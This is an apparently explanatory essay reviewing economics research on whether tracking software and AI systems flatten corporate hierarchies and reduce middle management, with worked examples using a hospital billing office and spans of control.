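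To find out who was making decisions, the researchers studied the wording of advertisements for non-managerial jobs. Terms linked to independent decisions, such as "minimal supervision" and "take initiative", became 5.2% more common, or about one extra term in every nine advertisements. Skills for working with colleagues, such as teamwork and negotiation, became 7.2% more common, or about one extra skill in every 33 advertisements.

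The main reason for caution is that firms chose whether to adopt the software. A new chief executive who wants a flatter company might buy Jira and hire fewer managers in the same year, so the software would appear to have caused a change she had already planned. Several checks make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Adopters and the comparison firms were on similar trends before adoption. Tableau, a program for making charts that does little for collaboration, did not reduce managerial intensity in the same way. The fall in managerial intensity also remained after the researchers accounted for cloud computing, agile development (a method of building software in short cycles) and several other influences.

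The evidence about who makes decisions was weaker. After the same adjustments, the increase in collaborative skills shrank from 0.030 to 0.017 per advertisement. Advertisements also show only what kind of employees a firm says it wants. A firm that used monitoring software to run with fewer managers might well also ask for people who need "minimal supervision".

All the estimates show a fall in managerial intensity, but its size is uncertain because it depends heavily on the method. The main figure uses online career profiles to count managers and company accounts to count all employees. When Gulati and colleagues took both numbers from the profiles, the fall was only 0.2 points and barely distinguishable from chance. When they counted first-line supervisors as managers, it was 1.7 points. They also tried to isolate the software's effect by using adoption among a firm's peers to predict the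 firm's own adoption, which gave a fall of 6.2 points.

Even the main estimate, a 3.2% fall in managerial intensity, is far from the removal of a layer. The software would have to repeat that effect more than 20 times to halve managerial intensity. The effect may be small partly because the software holds only what people enter in it. Much of what a project manager relays comes from meetings, emails and corridor conversations, and tracking software could do little with these in 2019.

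### What language models add

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can work directly from messages, meeting transcripts and documents that nobody has standardised. Earlier programs processed text more crudely. To turn text into numbers, finance researchers began by counting positive and negative words. Liberti and Petersen cite the sentence "The Dell Company has 100 million shares outstanding", which early word lists would have classed as extremely positive because "company", "share" and "outstanding" were all on the positive list. Language models rarely make that kind of mistake because they take account of the surrounding words.

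For the hospital project, this means the engineers no longer have to fill in a form. A model could go through the week's messages, work out which tasks are late and put the result in a table. With access to older messages, it might even learn that one engineer's "nearly there" usually means another three weeks. It would then do some of the translation that the department head relied on the project manager for.

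The work still has to leave a record. If the supplier mentions a delay over the telephone and nobody writes it down, the model cannot report it. Recording everything would help, but people may speak and write more carefully once they know that software will turn their words into a status report. An engineer who would admit to the project manager that he is stuck might not say so in a message that the department head's software will scan.

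A language model's summary also isn't hard information in the strict sense. Hard information means the same thing to everyone who reads it, while a model can give different answers to the same question. Armstrong and Shah (2026) recall in *Humans in the Loop* that this inconsistency was among companies' worries about ChatGPT when it first came out, along with its false statements. Readers can check a summary that links to the original messages, but checking takes up some of the time the summary saved.

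The same AI system could have either of the effects that Gulati and colleagues describe. If only the department head sees the weekly table, she can supervise more people and still makes the decisions. If the engineers see it too, they can notice that testing will clash with the data transfer and fix the problem themselves. The researchers add a third possibility, that AI makes work more complicated and increases the need for managers, at least in the early years.

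### Developers who coordinated less

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) is a large study of AI and coordination. It examines GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code as a developer types but did not itself coordinate work. Developers use the GitHub website to store and share code, much of it open-source, meaning anyone may use and change it. The developers in charge of a popular open-source project often spend much of their time answering requests and reviewing other people's contributions.

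When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub gave free access to developers whose projects ranked highly enough on a secret list. Developers just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, since they couldn't see or manipulate the ranking, so any sharp difference between them is likely to come from the free access.

Coding's share of recorded activity was 5.4 percentage points higher for developers just inside the cutoff, and project management's share was 10 points lower, a relative fall of about a quarter. Both effects peaked in the third quarter, then settled at a lower level for the rest of the two years. "Project management" means activity on GitHub, such as handling reported problems, organising project boards and reviewing proposed changes. It doesn't include managing budgets or deadlines, and the study counts actions rather than hours.

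Developers with access to Copilot seemed to need other people less. They requested fewer code reviews, assigned fewer problems to others and worked in projects with far fewer collaborators. Hoffmann and colleagues think that developers asked Copilot questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague. If so, AI can reduce coordination without relaying any information, because each person can do more of the work alone and projects with fewer people need fewer progress updates.

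The size of the effect is hard to accept, though. Only about 16% of the developers in the sample used Copilot in the first year. For project management's average share across all developers to fall by 10 points, its share among Copilot users would have had to fall by about 60 points, but the starting average was only about 40%. As the researchers point out, some developers probably used Copilot through company licences that the data missed. Something else may also have differed at the cutoff. Other statistical methods in the paper found an effect in the same direction, so the direction is more believable than the size.

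In addition, the people in this study were developers, not professional coordinators. They had taken on coordination because their projects were successful, and most would rather have been coding. The results are good news for them and lend some support to Dorsey and Botha's idea that people who build products could take over the remaining coordination. But they don't show what happens to employees whose whole job is to coordinate. Hoffmann and colleagues also did not observe any hierarchies, though they suggest that AI could flatten them.

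### AI in companies in 2026

More recent evidence comes from inside companies but is less precise. Armstrong, Shah and their team at MIT studied more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, mainly through interviews. They found companies using generative AI for three purposes: to speed up simple tasks that were delaying more valuable work, to help people learn an unfamiliar field, and to stand in for experts employees would otherwise have to consult.

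Using AI to stand in for experts comes closest to replacing a coordinator. An employee writing a document may need contributions from lawyers, engineers and accountants, and somebody has to collect and combine them. Some companies instead use AI to predict what each expert would say from that expert's past writing. In the hospital project, the project manager could ask the AI for the legal department's likely view of launching without one feature, and get an answer in a minute instead of a week.

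The prediction can only draw on the past, so if the lawyers changed their minds after a complaint last month and haven't written about it, the answer will be wrong and may be worded just as confidently. The lawyers also won't find out that the hospital is planning to drop a feature. They would have learned this in a meeting, where one of them might have raised an objection that nobody had thought to ask about.

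Few firms seem to use AI widely enough to replace a coordinator's whole network of contacts. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at work as "widespread but shallow". People use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers do. An engineer who uses AI to write her update and then emails it to the project manager saves some time, but the project manager still has to collect the update.

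Removing that step would require the firm to change how it reports progress. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen employees at 66 large firms access to Microsoft's AI assistant. It similarly argues that larger productivity gains often require firms to redesign their processes and move responsibilities between workers. Giving individual employees a tool is therefore a weak test of whether AI could replace a relay, because the relay usually stays in place.

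A report that combines many sources is more likely to contain an error. Suppose an AI agent collects the six weekly updates and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, about one report in four will contain at least one mistake. A project manager makes mistakes too, so a fair test would give both the same updates and count the errors each makes and catches. The manager might notice that an engineer's "done" contradicts what the supplier told her on Wednesday. The agent could notice this only if someone had recorded what the supplier said.

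In the companies that Armstrong and Shah studied, employees who used AI were moving from doing tasks to overseeing them. Some of this oversight was tedious checking, and some was skilled work on problems the AI couldn't solve. At the hospital, the project manager might check the agent's report instead of collecting updates.

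## How cheaper knowledge and communication change a hierarchy

Managers also solve problems that the people who report to them can't. An engineer who can't see why a batch of patient accounts won't load, for example, takes the problem to someone who has seen the fault before. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, built a theory of the firm around such referrals. Workers solve the common problems and refer the rest upward to people who know more. Economists now call a firm organized this way a knowledge hierarchy.

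New technology can make knowledge easier to acquire, which lets workers solve more problems on their own. It can also make communication easier, so workers may ask their manager for help more often. The theory is relevant to the middle layer because it separates these two changes.

### Why workers refer problems upward

Suppose a hospital's billing office handles claims that insurers have rejected. Seven in ten have a wrong code, and the other three involve a dispute about the treatment. Training a clerk costs the same for either kind. A clerk who learns only the codes refers three claims in ten to her manager, instead of the seven she would refer if she had learned only the disputes. So it is cheaper for clerks to learn the common problem and leave the exceptions to the manager.

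The office could train every clerk to handle everything. Nobody would need to ask for help, but the hospital would be paying all its clerks for knowledge that each seldom used. A manager who answers questions from ten clerks uses the same knowledge far more often, though she processes no claims of her own while she helps with theirs.

A hierarchy makes sense only if it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an electrical fault, which people take straight to an electrician. But a clerk with a strange rejection may not know whether she needs a lawyer, a doctor or a coding specialist, so she asks the person above her. If software could reliably send each question to the right colleague, the office would have less need for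 a manager to field them.

### The arithmetic of a manager's time

Assume that each clerk works on one claim a week. Let *u* be the share of claims the clerks can't solve, and *h* the share of the manager's week that each referral takes. Every clerk then uses *h* × *u* of the manager's week, so her span of control is:

span = 1/(*hu*)

If a referral takes one day of a five-day week, *h* is 0.2. If clerks fail to solve half their claims, *u* is 0.5 and the span is 10. Ten clerks together send the manager five claims a week, and each claim takes her a day.

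Suppose a better messaging system cuts the time for a referral to half a day. *h* falls to 0.1 and the span doubles to 20. Better training that halved the share of unsolved claims to 0.25 would, on its own, have the same effect. Both changes together would raise the span to 40. The formula sets no upper limit on the span because it leaves out the time a manager spends on each direct report regardless of how many questions they ask.

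The two improvements look equivalent only if nothing else changes, but the office also chooses how much its clerks need to know, and it will choose differently once referrals are cheap. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses a pay rule that makes this choice easy to calculate. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a clerk who can't solve any claims alone earns $800 a week. Each clerk earns that base plus $200 times the square of the share of claims she can solve, so a clerk who can solve half earns $850 and one who can solve all of them earns $1,000. The manager can solve every claim and also earns $1,000.

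The cost of a clerk includes the part of the manager's week that she uses.

| Share of claims the clerk can solve | Weekly cost if a referral takes a day | Weekly cost if a referral takes half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $962.50 | $887.50 |
| 50% | $950.00 | $900.00 |
| 75% | $962.50 | $937.50 |

When a referral takes a day, the office does best with clerks who can solve half their claims, but when it takes half a day, clerks who can solve only a quarter are cheaper. These less knowledgeable clerks refer 75% of claims instead of 50%, so the span rises to about 13, rather than the 20 it would reach if clerks still referred half. Faster communication also centralises decisions, because the manager now decides three-quarters of the claims instead of half.

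Cheaper knowledge has the opposite effect. If good training software reduced the premium for full knowledge from $200 to about $123, the office would do best with clerks who can solve 75% of claims themselves and refer the rest. The span would be 20.

Faster communication can even narrow the span. If a referral takes a day and a half, the office does best with clerks who can solve 75% of claims, and the span is 13.3. When the time falls to one day, the office switches to clerks who can solve 50%. Referrals double while the time for each falls by only a third, so the span drops to 10. It doesn't return to 13.3 until a referral takes half a day.

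The same reasoning applies one level up, between a manager and headquarters. Bloom and colleagues compare an ambassador with a nurse. A century ago, an ambassador far from home could decide on matters of war and peace because asking his government took so long. Once he could ask quickly, the government made the decisions. Nurses, by contrast, can now look up what only doctors once knew, so they diagnose many complaints themselves. For a middle manager, easier communication both brings more questions from below and moves decisions to the level above.

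The theory fits some coordination roles better than others. A billing manager usually knows more about claims than her clerks do. A project manager may know less about data transfer than any engineer on her team, and people come to her because she knows who is waiting for what or has the authority to settle a dispute. Making technical knowledge easier to obtain would therefore reduce the billing manager's work more than the project manager's.

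### What information and communication technology did in factories

Bloom and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of technology have opposite effects. They combined a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with data on the software used by about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Most were medium-sized firms, and the median plant had 153 employees.

They treated two kinds of software as making knowledge cheaper. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's records of orders, stocks, deliveries and finances in one system, where a plant manager can look them up. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing software helps production workers solve problems on the factory floor. They treated intranets, the internal networks that link a firm's sites, as making communication cheaper.

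The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and assigned tasks.

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP, and less autonomy by almost exactly the same amount in firms with intranets. Design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for workers and wider spans of control for plant managers. Workers in firms with intranets seemed to have less autonomy, but this link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Intranets had no clear relationship with spans of control, and the theory doesn't clearly predict one.

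The opposite effects of ERP and intranets are hard to explain in other ways. Both should have given plant managers more freedom if the technology mattered mainly because it helped plants coordinate with each other, and less if it mattered mainly because it let headquarters see what the plants were doing.

However, firms choose their own software, and a firm that already trusted its plant managers might have been keener to buy ERP. Bloom and colleagues therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, is based. Firms nearer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and distance from the town should have little other connection with who approves investments. ERP still increased plant managers' autonomy in this analysis, and the estimated effect was much larger than in the simple comparison, but also imprecise.

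The practical effects were modest. Bloom and colleagues calculated that a 60% increase in the use of design and manufacturing software would widen the plant manager's span by only 0.4%, partly because few firms had such software. A 60% increase in the use of ERP would raise plant managers' autonomy by about 0.04 standard deviations, which they equate to the effect of a 38% rise in the share of graduates on the staff. These results are more relevant to who makes decisions than to how many managers a firm needs.

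Their test also depends on classifying each technology correctly. Headquarters can read an ERP system too, so the argument holds only if ERP informs the plant manager more than it informs the people above him. Language models are harder to classify. A model makes knowledge easier to acquire when it explains billing codes to a clerk and makes communication easier when it drafts the manager's replies, and the hospital might buy a single product that does both.

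The tracking software that Gulati and colleagues studied raises the same difficulty, because it makes both knowledge easier to get and communication easier. Firms that adopted it advertised for staff who could work more independently, which fits easier access to knowledge better than easier communication.

### Delayering in large American firms

Delayering means removing one or more management layers from a firm. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) examines delayering using job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at more than 300 large US firms from 1986 to 1999. Over that period, more managers came to report directly to the chief executive, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. Division heads who moved closer to the top also received higher pay and larger long-term incentives.

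The timing fits the forecast that computers would thin out management, but the positions that disappeared were near the top of these companies, between the chief executive and the division heads. *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the change as a reduction in the ranks of middle managers, which goes further than the data allow. Ewens and Giroud, who find that firms lost layers after adopting AI, point out that these data cover only the top of the hierarchy. A division head who began reporting directly to the chief executive might have had as many layers beneath her as before, or more.

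It is also unclear how a chief executive's wider span affected the managers who reported to her. Rajan and Wulf interpret the wider span as delegation, partly because more division heads became company officers. In a knowledge hierarchy, though, easier communication can widen a chief executive's span while she makes more of the decisions herself.

The economist Peter Klein doubts that firms have generally become smaller and flatter. In *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, Klein (2013) argues that technology changes both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from other firms, so its overall effect on the size and shape of firms could go either way. He cites Wulf's own later summary of her research to support his view that the data don't show a general trend.

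Competition may have caused some of the delayering. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf used the same kind of data for 1986 to 1999. They treated trade liberalisation as a natural experiment, because lower trade barriers expose a firm to more competition for reasons largely unrelated to the software it has bought. They found that increased competition led firms to cut positions between the chief executive and division managers, and to have more people report directly to the chief executive. These firms also raised division managers' total pay and tied more of it to performance.

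Technology might still have helped if imports pushed firms into changes that their software had already made possible. But computers spread and trade barriers fell in the same years, so the delayering of the 1990s is weak evidence that computers alone remove managers.

### AI that acts alone and AI that only advises

In Garicano's model, only people have knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents that can also solve problems. In this model, less knowledgeable people become workers, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who spend their time on the problems that workers bring them. The AI agents all have the same level of knowledge, and there are more of them than people can work with.

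The results depend on whether the AI is autonomous. An autonomous AI can do a worker's job, answer questions as a solver does, or work alone. An advisory AI can only answer questions, so a person still has to do the work.

Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI basic if it knows about as much as an ordinary worker. Such AI makes routine work cheap, but the AI workers run into problems they can't solve. Demand for solvers rises, so the most knowledgeable human workers move up to become solvers. People who remain workers lose out in one respect, because the best solvers now help AI agents and leave less knowledgeable solvers to help the humans. Ide and Talamàs see a parallel in investment banks, where other researchers found junior analysts growing more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve the juniors.

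When an autonomous AI is advanced enough to match a solver's knowledge, people move in the other direction. Workers can now get expert answers cheaply from the AI, so the least knowledgeable solvers go back to being workers. The remaining solvers each help more workers than before, because each worker needs less of their time.

Advisory AI competes with solvers but not with workers. Human solvers don't have to answer the questions it answers, so the economy needs fewer solvers, and those with the least knowledge move into production. This happens even if the AI has no more knowledge than an ordinary worker, as long as it has enough to be useful to someone.

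The table shows the model's solutions under the settings that Ide and Talamàs use in their charts, to give a sense of scale. Knowledge is spread evenly, from people who can't solve any problems to people who can solve them all, and answering a question takes half as long as doing a piece of work.

| | People who help human workers | People who help AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | none |
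| Autonomous AI that can solve 42.5% of problems | 17% | 30% |
| Autonomous AI that can solve 85% of problems | 10% | 5% |
| Advisory AI that can solve 42.5% of problems | 19% | none |
| Advisory AI that can solve 85% of problems | 2% | none |

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. With the basic autonomous AI, the share of people who solve problems for others, whether human or AI, nearly doubles from 24% to 47%, but fewer people solve problems for other humans. A survey would therefore find many more managers if it counted everyone who supervises people or AI, but fewer if it counted only those with human subordinates.

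Autonomous and advisory AI also affect pay differently. With autonomous AI, people who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, and any gains go to people towards either end of the range of knowledge. The most knowledgeable gain unless AI can solve everything. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI's knowledge is above a threshold within the range of ordinary workers' knowledge. If it is just above that threshold, these workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before, but they keep a larger share of what the firm produces. Advisory AI benefits the least knowledgeable most, since they get free advice without competing with it for work. Total output is higher when the AI is autonomous.

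The pay results give some support to the premise that people above and below gain at the expense of the middle. However, "the middle" in this model means people whose knowledge is close to the AI's. As the AI improves, the middle shifts upward from people who do routine work to those who solve problems for them.

Nobody becomes unemployed in the main model, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is more work than people and AI agents together can do. They also consider a case where computing is so plentiful that this assumption fails. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people continue to solve the problems it can't.

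### AI that makes mistakes

In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI agent is as good as a person with the same knowledge, and it passes along any problem it can't solve. But real AI systems sometimes give wrong answers that look right. Xu and colleagues model this weakness in a paper revised in March 2026. They assume that a mistake could cost the firm so much that the firm has a person check everything the AI produces, and that people can check only work they understand.

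Xu and colleagues model a firm with workers and experts. The experts represent the part of middle management that handles exceptions and checks quality. The firm can use AI in four ways.

| Use of AI | What the AI does | Who checks it | Knowledge the firm wants from workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating workers' tasks | Does the easier tasks itself | Workers | More than before |
| Assisting workers | Helps them solve harder problems | Experts | Less than before |
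| Automating experts' advice | Answers workers' questions first | Experts | Less than before |
| Assisting experts | Helps them answer questions faster | Experts | Less than before |

In all four cases, the span of control first narrows and later widens as the AI improves, but for different reasons.

When AI automates workers' tasks, the number of workers falls first. In the billing office example, if each referral takes a manager half a day, clerks can solve 25 of the 100 claims a week and refer 75, so the office needs 100 clerks and 7.5 managers. Suppose an AI system handles the easiest claims and gets one in ten wrong. A clerk would need 40% of the usual time to check a claim and 80% to redo one.

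| Share of claims the AI handles | Clerks | Managers | Clerks per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| 25% | 87 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 80% | 58 | 2.0 | 29.2 |

As long as the AI handles only the easy claims, managers keep almost all of their work, because clerks never referred those claims to them. The office cuts 13% of its clerks but only about 5% of its managers. It also looks for slightly better clerks, since it has fewer to pay and each referral costs as much as before.

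When the AI handles 80% of claims, the clerks must know enough to check all of that work, including many claims they used to refer to a manager. Managers still handle only the hardest 20%, so the office needs few of them. If the AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the separate layer of experts disappears, and everyone left knows how to do everything.

When AI assists workers instead, it suggests answers to problems beyond their knowledge. A clerk can't tell whether such an answer is right, so a manager has to check it. The office can also save money by hiring less knowledgeable clerks, which gives managers more answers to check. While the AI is weak, the extra checking takes more of the managers' time than the AI saves. As the AI improves, it eventually saves more time than the checking takes, and each manager can supervise more clerks.

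When AI automates the experts' advice, the change is abrupt. The firm has no reason to adopt the system until it can answer a wide enough range of questions. Once the firm adopts it, the firm requires less knowledge of its workers, and experts have far more AI-guided work to check. The span of control drops, then widens as the AI takes over more of the questions that experts still answer themselves. Widening the AI's range further doesn't affect how much the firm wants its workers to know, although reducing its errors would lead the firm to accept even less knowledge.

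AI that assists experts works like cheaper communication in Garicano's model, except that experts lose time when it makes mistakes. The earlier figures for the billing office therefore apply. As the time for a referral falls from a day and a half to a day, the number of managers needed for 100 clerks rises from 7.5 to 10, because the office hires clerks who ask more questions. The number falls back to 7.5 when a referral takes half a day.

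Demand for experts can therefore hold steady or rise as AI improves. In the first use, experts keep the hard problems. In the others, the firm saves on workers' knowledge and relies more on experts to make up for it. Xu and colleagues warn that a firm that removes managers early because it expects AI to make them unnecessary may lack people to handle exceptions and catch errors.

"Early" in this model refers to how capable the AI is, not to a number of years. If AI improves quickly, a firm could pass through the whole period of narrower spans before it finishes reorganising. The model doesn't predict how long managers' advantage will last.

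The assumption that a person checks everything may also be wrong. A hospital might check every claim above $10,000 and only a sample of the rest, or use a second AI system to look for errors. Experts would then spend less time checking, and spans could widen sooner. Xu and colleagues say their predictions fit best where answers are clearly right or wrong and mistakes have serious consequences, as in software, law and finance. They assume that AI's error rate stays the same as its capability rises, but their main results also held when they let the rate fall.

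The firm has only two layers, which is a bigger limitation for the question of the middle layer. The billing manager's boss may use the same AI and might start checking the clerks' work directly. Xu and colleagues leave firms with more layers to future research.

### Evidence that would distinguish the models

Records of who asks whom for help would distinguish these models better than a count of managers, since a rise or fall in that count could fit several of them. If AI mainly makes knowledge cheaper, fewer questions should reach managers. If it mainly makes communication cheaper, managers should receive more questions and spend less time on each. If it acts as an adviser, workers should ask the software questions they used to ask a manager. The model of Xu and colleagues would gain support if managers spent a growing share of their time checking AI output.

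The two models of AI differ most clearly on who remains in routine work after AI takes over part of it. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a basic autonomous AI moves the most knowledgeable routine workers into solving problems, so those who remain know less on average. In Xu and colleagues' model, a firm that automates workers' tasks keeps fewer workers and wants them to know more. Job advertisements and the qualifications of new staff could show which is happening. The comparison needs care because Ide and Talamàs model a whole economy in which wages adjust, while Xu and colleagues model a single firm that takes wages as given.

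Career histories would help show how capable the AI is relative to the people it works with. If many routine workers move into jobs that involve solving other people's problems, the AI is probably acting as a basic autonomous worker. Movement in the other direction is harder to interpret, because an advanced autonomous AI, an advisory AI and better communication would each push some problem solvers back into routine work. Pay could help distinguish an autonomous AI from an advisory one, because the most knowledgeable people do better with an autonomous AI and the least knowledgeable do better with an advisory one.

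Researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years to test whether spans of control narrow and then widen. They would also have to record how each office used AI. One hospital office might automate claims while another used AI to help managers answer questions, and if spans widened in the first and narrowed in the second, the hospital's average might not change. Payroll data would not show the cause, because they list a person as a manager whether she answers clerks' questions, checks an AI system's work or supervises AI agents.

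## Why the pressure could be greatest in the middle

A wider span of control means that a firm needs fewer managers, but it doesn't determine which ones the firm cuts. One argument that the pressure is greatest in the middle is that, by simple arithmetic, wider spans remove a larger share of the managers between the first line and the top than of first-line managers. Another is that middle managers are expensive to employ but don't have the responsibilities that protect executives. A third argument concerns a person's place in a chain of work, and the research on it is mixed.

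### The arithmetic of layers

A firm with 4,096 line workers and four direct reports for every manager needs 1,024 first-line managers, 256 managers to supervise them, and so on up to one chief executive. Suppose software then lets every manager supervise eight people.

| | Span of 4 | Span of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Line workers | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| First-line managers | 1,024 | 512 |
| Managers between the first line and the top | 340 | 72 |
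| Chief executive | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the number of people who report to each manager halves the number of first-line managers, but it cuts the next level to a quarter (from 256 to 64) and the one above that to an eighth (from 64 to 8). Overall, the firm goes from six management layers to four and loses 79% of its managers above the first line.

First-line supervisors still account for most of the lost posts, 512 out of 780, even though each middle manager faced a higher risk.

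The result also depends on spans widening at every level. If the software helped only first-line managers, the firm would have half as many of them (512) and half as many managers between them and the top (170). If it helped only the managers higher up, the firm would keep all 1,024 first-line managers and cut the 340 above them to 146.

Xu and colleagues' model, however, predicts that spans narrow while AI is still weak. By the same arithmetic, a firm whose spans narrowed from eight to four would need 340 managers in the middle instead of 72.

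A firm that removes layers without shrinking its workforce has to widen its spans, and each further layer is harder to remove. With 4,096 line workers, six layers require an average span of 4, five layers 5.3, four layers 8 and three layers 16. (The average is the geometric mean, which gives the number of line workers when multiplied by itself once per layer.) *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* uses this relationship to show how AI could flatten a firm. But the result depends on an assumption that a sceptic would dispute, which is that once AI is available, a firm with more layers than it would choose without AI can remove one at no extra cost.

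### Savings and feasibility

The same paper offers an explanation that doesn't depend on spans. In its model, a firm replaces a person with AI only if the AI is cheaper after allowing for risk. Suppose a manager costs $120,000 a year and her mistakes cost another $10,000 on average. An AI system costs $40,000 to run, but the firm expects it to cause $100,000 a year in errors, fines and lost trust. The firm keeps the manager, because she costs $130,000 in total and the AI costs $140,000.

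People cost more at each higher level, so the firm would save most by replacing those at the top. But senior people also answer to regulators, courts and the public, which makes them the hardest to replace. The paper multiplies the saving at each level by the feasibility of replacing someone there, which gives an index of exposure. With invented numbers, a firm with five levels might look like this:

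| Level | Saving | Feasibility | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 16 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Senior managers | 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Middle managers | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| First-line managers | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Line workers | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each step down the hierarchy halves the saving, so exposure rises only if feasibility more than doubles. Feasibility quadruples from the chief executive to the senior managers and triples at the next step. After that it rises by only a third, so exposure peaks at the third level.

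The paper calls this pattern a single-crossing condition. Going down the hierarchy, gains in feasibility outweigh the falling savings down to some level, and below that level they never do. The researchers assume this condition rather than deriving it from the model's costs or measuring it in any firm. With the same savings but different feasibility figures, the peak would fall at a different level.

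| Feasibility, from top to bottom | Exposure, from top to bottom | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 4.8, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | Chief executive |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.16, 0.24, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | Line workers |

The second row could describe a company where AI answers customers well but managers' work depends on trust. Exposure also depends on pay. If each level cost only 20% more than the one below, the original feasibility figures would make first-line managers the most exposed.

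The index also measures exposure per post, without accounting for the number of posts. With a span of four, the five-level firm has 16 middle managers and 256 line workers. Multiplying exposure by headcount gives about 38 for the middle managers and 230 for the line workers, so a firm looking for the largest total saving would start with the line workers.

Fixed costs strengthen this objection. The model spreads the cost of developing an AI system over the number of times the firm deploys it. If a firm spends $1 million adapting a system to one kind of job, the cost is $62,500 for each of 16 middle managers but only about $3,900 for each of 256 line workers. The difference matters less for a general-purpose system that needs little adapting.

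According to the paper, a fall in the number of middle managers would not by itself confirm the theory. Researchers would also need to know which tasks had moved to AI, what the firm saved at each level and what had stopped it from replacing people elsewhere.

### Position in a chain of work

People in the middle of a workflow may be harder to replace than those at either end. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another. Each can see whether the person just before them did their job. The boss sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and pays each worker a bonus if it does.

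For example, three people at the hospital transfer patient accounts to the new billing system. The first extracts the data, the second converts it and the third loads it. Under the cheapest bonus scheme, anyone who sees the previous person slack will slack too. This keeps the first worker from slacking, because the other two would follow.

Suppose doing the job properly costs each worker $1,000 worth of effort. A neglected task still comes out right half the time, and the transfer succeeds only if all three tasks do. If the first worker slacks, the others follow and the chance of success falls from 100% to 12.5%. Because slacking would make him so likely to lose his bonus, $1,143 is enough to keep him working. The last worker has nobody after him, so his slacking cuts the chance only to 50%, and he needs a bonus of $2,000.

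An AI system in this model also costs $1,000, but it always does its task. If it takes the middle position, the third worker sees a finished conversion and carries on, even if the first worker slacked. The chance of success is now 50% if the first worker slacks, so he needs $2,000 as well.

| Whom the AI replaces | Expected cost to the hospital |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $4,476 |
| The middle worker | $5,000 |
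| The first worker, or the last | $4,333 |
| The first in 45% of projects and the last in 55% | $4,266 |

Replacing the middle worker costs more than replacing nobody. The cheapest option is to alternate between replacing the first and last workers without telling the team where the AI is. Cheng and colleagues prove that in a three-person team, the best strategy never replaces the middle worker, and the last worker is at least as likely to be replaced as the first. The middle worker's bonus also rises from $1,333 to $1,633.

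They find something similar when several people work at the same time and a central person, possibly a manager, sees what each has done before doing his own part. If the workers' efforts reinforce each other strongly enough, the best strategy is to replace only the people around the central person. This arrangement resembles a coordination role more than the chain does.

The protection has limits. If AI were cheap and plentiful enough, the firm would replace everyone. Cheng and colleagues also accept that a middle worker who is less skilled or more expensive than the others might be at risk. A firm that could program the AI to stop whenever the previous worker slacked would always replace the last worker, because he costs the most.

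More importantly, the middle worker is in the middle of a workflow, not a hierarchy. The three workers are equals, and none supervises or schedules anyone. The result applies to a manager only to the extent that her presence lets others see who has done their work.

Tracking software could provide that visibility instead. If a dashboard showed the third worker that the first had skipped his task, the third would slack even if AI did the middle task. The first worker would then need a bonus of only $1,333, and replacing the middle worker would cost $4,333, the same as replacing either of the others. The middle worker is safe in the original model partly because the third worker can learn what the first did only through him.

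*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives a reason a step in the middle could be more exposed. Handing a step in an automated sequence back to a person adds a check. To avoid that check, the firm may leave the step to AI even when a person does it better.

Suppose AI collects the project manager's updates and drafts her weekly report, and gets each task right 90% of the time. Between these tasks, the updates have to be compared with the plan, which takes her 15 minutes and which AI gets right only 60% of the time. Checking any AI output takes her 10 minutes, and the AI starts again if the output is wrong. If the comparison were the only task, she should do it herself, since checking the AI's attempts would take about 17 minutes on average. But if she does it between the two AI tasks, she has to check the updates and the report separately, and the whole job takes about 37 minutes. If AI does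 all three tasks, she checks only the report, which takes about 21 minutes, including failed attempts.

To test this idea, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. After allowing for the type of occupation or activity, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task immediately before or after. Whether AI did a task two steps away made no clear difference. Runs of consecutive AI tasks had an average length of only 1.45, so long automated sequences were rare. The results are correlations, and a language model estimated the order of the tasks because O*NET doesn't record it.

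Cheng and colleagues focus on the effort of keeping people working, while the chaining model focuses on the effort of checking AI. Coordinators who work between people may therefore be relatively safe, but those who work between AI agents may be doing the last manual step in an otherwise automated process.

### The supervision AI can't remove

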